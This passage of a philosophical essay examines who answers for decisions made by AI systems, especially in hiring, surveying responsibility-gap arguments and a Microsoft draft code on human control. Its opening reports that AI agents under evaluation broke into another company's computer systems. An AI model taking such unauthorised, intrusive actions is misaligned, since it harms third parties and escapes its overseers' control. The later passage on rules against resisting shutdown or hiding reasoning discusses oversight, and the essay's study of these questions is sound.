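The most prominent test so far is also in California. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into another company's computer systems. On 16 November the state sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The agents are not defendants. Investigators have studied their messages for signs of a motive, but the state's case depends on what OpenAI should have foreseen and prevented, regardless of the agents' reasons.

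## What people would still answer for

Suppose a hiring system qualified as the author of its decisions. It chose its criterion for reasons, it can defend or revise that criterion, and a tribunal can overrule it. The firm that uses the system and the vendor that built it might then want to send it every complaint.

Delegation between people suggests that even if an AI system could answer for a decision, the people who gave it that role would still have to answer for doing so. A director who appoints a capable deputy still answers for the appointment. His long record of fair decisions may make the choice easy to justify, but she still has to justify it, and he can't excuse an unfair decision by saying she should have watched him more closely.

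Walton makes the same distinction between a machine and the recruiter who uses it. Even a machine that could answer for itself, he writes, "would answer for what it does, not for her putting it to use". A firm would usually have more to answer for than the director, because by deploying one system it decides how it will treat everyone who applies. To use invented numbers, if 40,000 people apply and the system unfairly rejects one in 200, it wrongs 200 people. Nobody at the firm could have predicted which 200, but they could have predicted that there would be some, and they should be able to say what they did to find them. The vendor also shaped the system's outlook far more than an employer shapes a deputy's, and the system may have had no say in taking the job, which the deputy could have turned down.

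The system's abilities would still affect what the firm has to defend. If the system cannot judge merit at all, the firm has to explain why it let the system decide a question about merit. If it can, the firm can reply that it picked a competent judge, and the argument is then about the firm's evidence for thinking so.

### The dispute over responsibility gaps

Most philosophers who write about responsibility gaps have had in mind machines that cannot answer for anything. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004. As Walton explains the argument, people normally trace a harm to a manufacturer or operator who could have foreseen or controlled it. When a machine keeps learning from data that nobody has fully inspected, there may be no such person. Matthias thought this would leave nobody responsible, not that it would make the machine responsible. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility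 in the age of AI*, quotes his warning that this threatens "the moral framework of society".

Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion in 2007 by elimination. He imagined an autonomous weapon that commits an atrocity. The programmer could not predict what it would do, the commander did not choose the particular act, and the machine cannot justly be blamed.

Daniel Tigard replied in 2021 that there is no such gap. He argues that our ways of holding others responsible are already varied and flexible enough to extend to new technological agents. Peter Königs argued in 2022 that writers on the gap had not properly specified when it arises and had exaggerated the harm it would do. One supposed harm is that people will lose trust in the law if it cannot punish anyone for a machine's crime. Königs answers that courts can impose sanctions for the sake of future safety, and that this can satisfy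 the public's desire for justice.

If the machine could answer, Matthias's gap would shrink. An applicant who found no responsible human could still put his complaint to the system, but he might get no compensation, because the system may own nothing. Sparrow would change his mind least, because he excludes machines on the ground that they cannot suffer punishment, and a system could argue well without being able to suffer. Tigard already expects our practices to accommodate new agents. Königs could welcome an answerable machine as a convenience, but he never thought much depended on having one.

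Walton accepts much of what Tigard and Königs say but thinks they do not address the recruiter's problem. If the practice is flexible, people can always find someone to hold answerable, even if nobody ever decided what merit should mean. In the first firm, that would be the recruiter. An answerable machine would supply the missing decision only if it really chose the criterion. A system that could discuss merit intelligently but had taken its standard unexamined from old hiring records would be in the recruiter's position.

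### Too many people to ask

Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that AI brings too much responsibility rather than too little. He holds that a person is answerable for a harm if two things are true:

1. She caused the harm or contributed to it.
2. She already had a duty to guard against harm of that type.

Kiener calls this *strict moral answerability* because it requires no fault. His main example, from Bernard Williams, is a careful lorry driver who kills a child through sheer bad luck. The driver had a duty to guard against accidents, and he caused one. Kiener thinks the child's parents have a right to an answer from him, even if they already know that he drove well. The driver may answer briefly that he did his best and that what happened was beyond his control.

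Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, that a reason we fail to satisfy does not disappear. If I should take my children to the beach today but cannot, I have a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow. The driver can no longer avoid the accident, so the next best thing is to acknowledge his part in it and explain himself. If he dismissed it as bad luck, he would insult the parents on top of their loss. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what the driver owes and does not claim to have proved it.

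Smith and Shoemaker tie answerability to a person's judgments, and the death reflects no judgment of the driver's. Shoemaker explicitly denies that the driver is answerable for it. On their view, the parents could ask him to justify his *driving*, and the rest of what he owes them might be sympathy and an honest account. The short answer that Kiener imagines fits this description quite well. But the driver has to face the parents' questions on either view, and Kiener's argument about AI requires little more than that.

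The argument depends on how many people are in the same position as the driver. In one example, Carol writes software that speeds a self-driving car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, who owns the car, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car accelerates, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, and neither person was at fault, but Kiener holds both answerable. He would excuse Carol if Dan's settings had caused the crash and a fault in her backup system would have caused it only if those settings had not. In a real crash, testers, regulators, interface designers and executives may all have contributed, and all of them had duties to guard against it.

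Nobody can hold all these people to account in practice, and singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

An answerable machine would add to the number of parties who must answer for a decision, but it might also make answers easier to get. A hiring system can reply to thousands of applicants, which no group of engineers could do. Applicants would also have a reason to go to it first, because it chose the criterion, and Kiener allows people to start with whoever bears the most responsibility. The engineers might object that the system's free choice came between their work and the rejection, much as courts sometimes hold that one person's free act breaks the causal chain from another's. On Kiener's account, they would remain answerable as long as they had contributed to the rejection and had a duty to guard against unfair ones. The main danger is practical, because people may stop questioning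 the engineers if the system answers every letter politely.

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, offer a mathematical argument on the other side. They model groups in which people and AI agents influence one another in a loop, and they lay down four conditions for assigning responsibility to individual parties:

1. A party is responsible only for what it helped to cause.
2. Its share is no greater than its ability to foresee the outcome.
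3. At least one party has more than a trivial share.
4. The shares add up to the whole.

The paper proves that no scheme can meet all four requirements once the agents' autonomy, measured from 0 to 1, passes a threshold of 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of parties in the smallest such loop. In a simplified case, a recruiter and a system form a loop of two, so the threshold is 0.5. If the system's autonomy is 0.6, each party can foresee only 40% of what happens. Their shares then total at most 80%, leaving at least 20% that belongs to no one.

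The fourth condition assumes that there is a fixed total of responsibility to divide. Kiener follows Zimmerman in rejecting this assumption. If two assassins shoot the same victim, neither can plead that the other's guilt reduces his own. Without a fixed total, there is no missing 20%. The theorem is more worrying for a court that has to divide a bill for damages than for an applicant who wants reasons. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves conclude only that highly autonomous groups need forms of accountability that several parties share.

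### Volunteering to answer

If singling out a few people is unjust, one of them could volunteer to answer for the harm. Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, argues that people can make themselves answerable for harm done by AI just by declaring that they are. He compares this to consent, where a patient permits a surgeon to operate just by communicating the intention to do so. Philosophers call this kind of ability a *normative power*.

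Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens had earlier suggested that a military commander should accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever her autonomous weapons do. Kiener thinks this cannot work. A commander who was at fault deserves blame whether or not she accepted it, and accepting blame cannot make it fit a commander who was not at fault, just as people do not become hateful by announcing that they are. Answerability does not require fault, so someone can take it on voluntarily, before or after the harm. As Gogoshin summarises the proposal, the volunteer must explain what happened and may have to apologise, check on the people harmed and take steps to prevent it from happening again. Only those involved in developing or using the system can volunteer.

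Critics object that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing. Kiener can reply, using the abundance view from his later work, that the volunteer was already answerable. By stepping forward, she permits others to hold her to account without treating her unfairly.

Volunteering to answer for a decision has limits, however, when the criterion came from a machine. A manager who volunteers to answer for the hiring system's rejections gives applicants a person to talk to, but the judgment still isn't hers. She has to find out the system's reasons before she can defend them, and she may then disagree with them. If the system can answer for itself, applicants need her less, though they may need her again once the vendor has replaced the version that rejected them.

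### Replacing an action with behaviour

In her thesis, Semler argues that it can be wrong to hand a moral decision to an existing AI system even if the system decides well. In her example, an executive named Camilla has to dismiss one of two employees to save money. One of them is the right choice, but Camilla doesn't have time to work out which, and company policy lets her delegate. She could toss a coin, ask her assistant manager or use an AI system. The coin is obviously unacceptable. Semler stipulates that the assistant manager and the system would both pick the person Camilla would have picked and could both supply the right justification, but she still thinks Camilla should ask the assistant manager.

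The assistant acts, but in Semler's view the system only behaves, because it has no beliefs or intentions. Suppose Fabiana loses her job and thinks her colleague should have been let go instead. If the assistant decided, he may have wronged her, and she can demand an apology or an acknowledgement of the injustice. If the system decided, it has harmed her but cannot have wronged her, just as a gust of wind cannot wrong the man it knocks over. Semler argues that this does not leave Fabiana better off, even though being wronged is bad, because a right to a fair decision means little if nobody involved can violate it, since then nobody can respect it either.

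Fabiana's complaint is that she should not have lost her job. Semler says that blaming Camilla for wronging her misidentifies the wrong, because Camilla can answer only for letting an algorithm decide.

This last step is doubtful. If Camilla had tossed a coin and dismissed the loser, Fabiana would surely say that *Camilla* had dismissed her unfairly, not just that she had chosen a bad method. The same seems true when the method is an AI system, at least if Camilla or the company carries out the result. Semler's point is stronger if we put it in terms of reasons. Fabiana can ask why Camilla preferred her colleague, but Camilla never formed a preference.

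Once the system is a moral agent, the part of the argument about Fabiana mostly no longer applies, because the system can wrong her and she can bring her complaint to the party that misjudged her. Semler thinks a weaker version still applies to systems that can act wrongly but cannot bear responsibility, since Fabiana would have a real grievance and nobody to hold responsible for it.

Semler also worries about the people who delegate, and this objection holds up better. She imagines a world in which people leave all moral decisions to accurate machines and do little except set up the machines. They would lose moral skills through lack of practice and lose contact with one another. Making the machines moral agents would not give people more practice. Semler admits that the same considerations might count against delegating to other people. But when a director leaves the hard choices to her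 deputy, the deputy at least gets better at making them and may one day train someone else.

Her conclusion about present systems has exceptions. She sees nothing wrong with letting software schedule meetings, even though somebody has to wait. She also allows that Fabiana could waive her claim and choose the machine, as long as Fabiana, not Camilla, makes the choice.

### Decisions that people may owe one another

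Some decisions might belong to people however capable machines become. In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (*Philosophy of AI*, 2026), Susienka argues for a right to a human decision in some high-stakes cases, such as when a judge passes sentence or a doctor decides on treatment. She assumes that the AI would reach the same conclusions as human experts but thinks that something would still be missing.

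A sentence decided by a machine lacks *recognition respect*, Stephen Darwall's term for the respect owed to everyone simply as a person. Susienka thinks that a defendant facing life in prison is entitled to have someone understand what the sentence will do to her particular life, endorse the sentence and tell her. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight of the decision. A judge who reads out a machine's result or signs whatever it recommends has not done this. Susienka adds that judges who have to pass sentences themselves must keep asking whether the law is just.

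Susienka doubts that an AI system could bear this responsibility, since it has no shared vulnerability with the people it judges. Even if it could, she thinks, it would lack the obligations that people have to one another through their relationships. But many of these obligations come with a job. A new judge owes a defendant nothing special until the case reaches her court, and then she owes a great deal. If a machine could understand those duties, it is unclear why it could not also acquire them by appointment. Susienka's argument about vulnerability is stronger, and it depends on whether a decision-maker must be able to suffer what it imposes.

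She also objects that an algorithm judges people as members of statistical groups, though doctors rely on statistics too. Her objection is a fair criticism of a tool that scores defendants partly by their postcode, but it applies less to a system that interviews each applicant and revises its assessment of one of them.

The people affected may care more about accuracy and fairness. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a court's judges give unjustly long sentences to 100 of every 1,000 defendants, and a machine would give them to 40. For the other 60, being seen as an individual would mean extra years in prison. Susienka concedes that someone repeatedly mistreated by a biased justice system might prefer an AI judge, and she would not stop them from having one. She cites a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI, though she takes it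 as a sign of how far trust between people has fallen. She also points out that machines often inherit the justice system's bias. COMPAS, an American program that predicts reoffending, wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones.

So the right makes most sense as one that its holder can waive. That would not settle every case, because the victim and the defendant both have an interest in the sentence and may want different judges. Hiring has a weaker claim to protection than sentencing. An applicant and a recruiter usually have no prior relationship, and Susienka expects the protected decisions to concern liberty, health and relationships, with the exact boundaries left to public debate. The right would also be worth little if the human spent forty seconds on the file, because Susienka wants people to receive attention, and employing a recruiter does not guarantee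 it.

### Keeping machines out of the role

A developer can also decide that its machines should not hold the role. On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a draft "Humanist AI Code of Conduct" for its own models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document intended to keep people in meaningful control. Under the draft, models may not resist correction or shutdown, expand their own goals or hide their reasoning from reviewers, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*. A model must fail any task it cannot finish without breaking a rule. The draft ranks a set of absolute prohibitions above the policies of the business using the model, and those policies above the wishes of the individual user.

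Microsoft also states that its models are not conscious, and it rejects welfare and rights for them. "We reject the pursuit of legal personhood," it writes, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*. Anthropic, by contrast, writes in its constitution for Claude that it is deeply uncertain whether Claude could have moral status. As of September, Microsoft was not yet training models on the draft code. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reports that the company opened a six-week consultation and planned a revised version for late 2026, to guide its models from 2027.

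Few of these rules would prevent a machine from being answerable. Employees accept correction and dismissal, and judges accept that a higher court may overrule them. A ban on hidden reasoning would help anyone who wanted a true explanation. The ban on expanding goals could matter more, depending on how Microsoft interprets it. A model told to staff a department might have to ask the firm what makes a good colleague instead of working it out, and people would then be choosing the criterion again.

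The statement about consciousness does not settle the matter either, because whether something is conscious and whether it can justify a decision are separate questions. Microsoft concedes that the science of AI consciousness is "far from settled", but it also has a practical reason for the statement, which is that it thinks models trained to imitate conscious states would be harder to control. The code is therefore better evidence of what Microsoft wants its models to be than of what machines can become. Because Microsoft insists that its models are subordinate tools, it also cannot easily tell an injured person to take a complaint to the model.

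Gogoshin shares the wish for human control but thinks the search for someone to blame is a mistake. Gogoshin assumes that machines cannot be morally responsible, and that gaps in responsibility therefore exist, and asks what we would lose. On this account, responsibility practices mainly serve to encourage people to behave well and to get harms repaired. Blame often serves both purposes badly, because people who fear it hide their errors.

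Gogoshin borrows an example from the philosopher Bruce Waller about the carmaker Toyota. In its early years, Toyota fired workers for assembly-line mistakes, so they hid small faults until these became large ones. It later treated each fault as information about the whole process and thanked the workers who reported it, and the cars improved. Air traffic controllers made far fewer errors after a similar change. Gogoshin wants a similar approach to AI, with most of the effort made before anyone uses a system. Everyone with a legitimate stake should know what the system does and how often it fails, and should consent to its use. They would then share responsibility for the results.

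The examples support giving up blame more than giving up answers. Toyota's workers had to say what had gone wrong, and they did so more honestly once it was safe. Kiener likewise thinks people should ask for answers first and consider blame only if the answers reveal a fault. Hiring also differs from air traffic control, where everyone wants the planes to stay apart. A firm may benefit from a criterion that is unfair to people who have been ill, and if it regards the result as a success, it will not report it as a fault. The applicants who lose out are unlikely to have taken part in the decision to use the system, since nobody knew who they would be.

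Gogoshin is more convincing about what machines need. Most of the time we want them to be reliable, and a machine can follow good norms reliably without understanding the moral reasons behind them. That is enough for a system that checks nursing licences, but not for one that decides what makes a good nurse, because then the firm relies on the machine to supply the norm.
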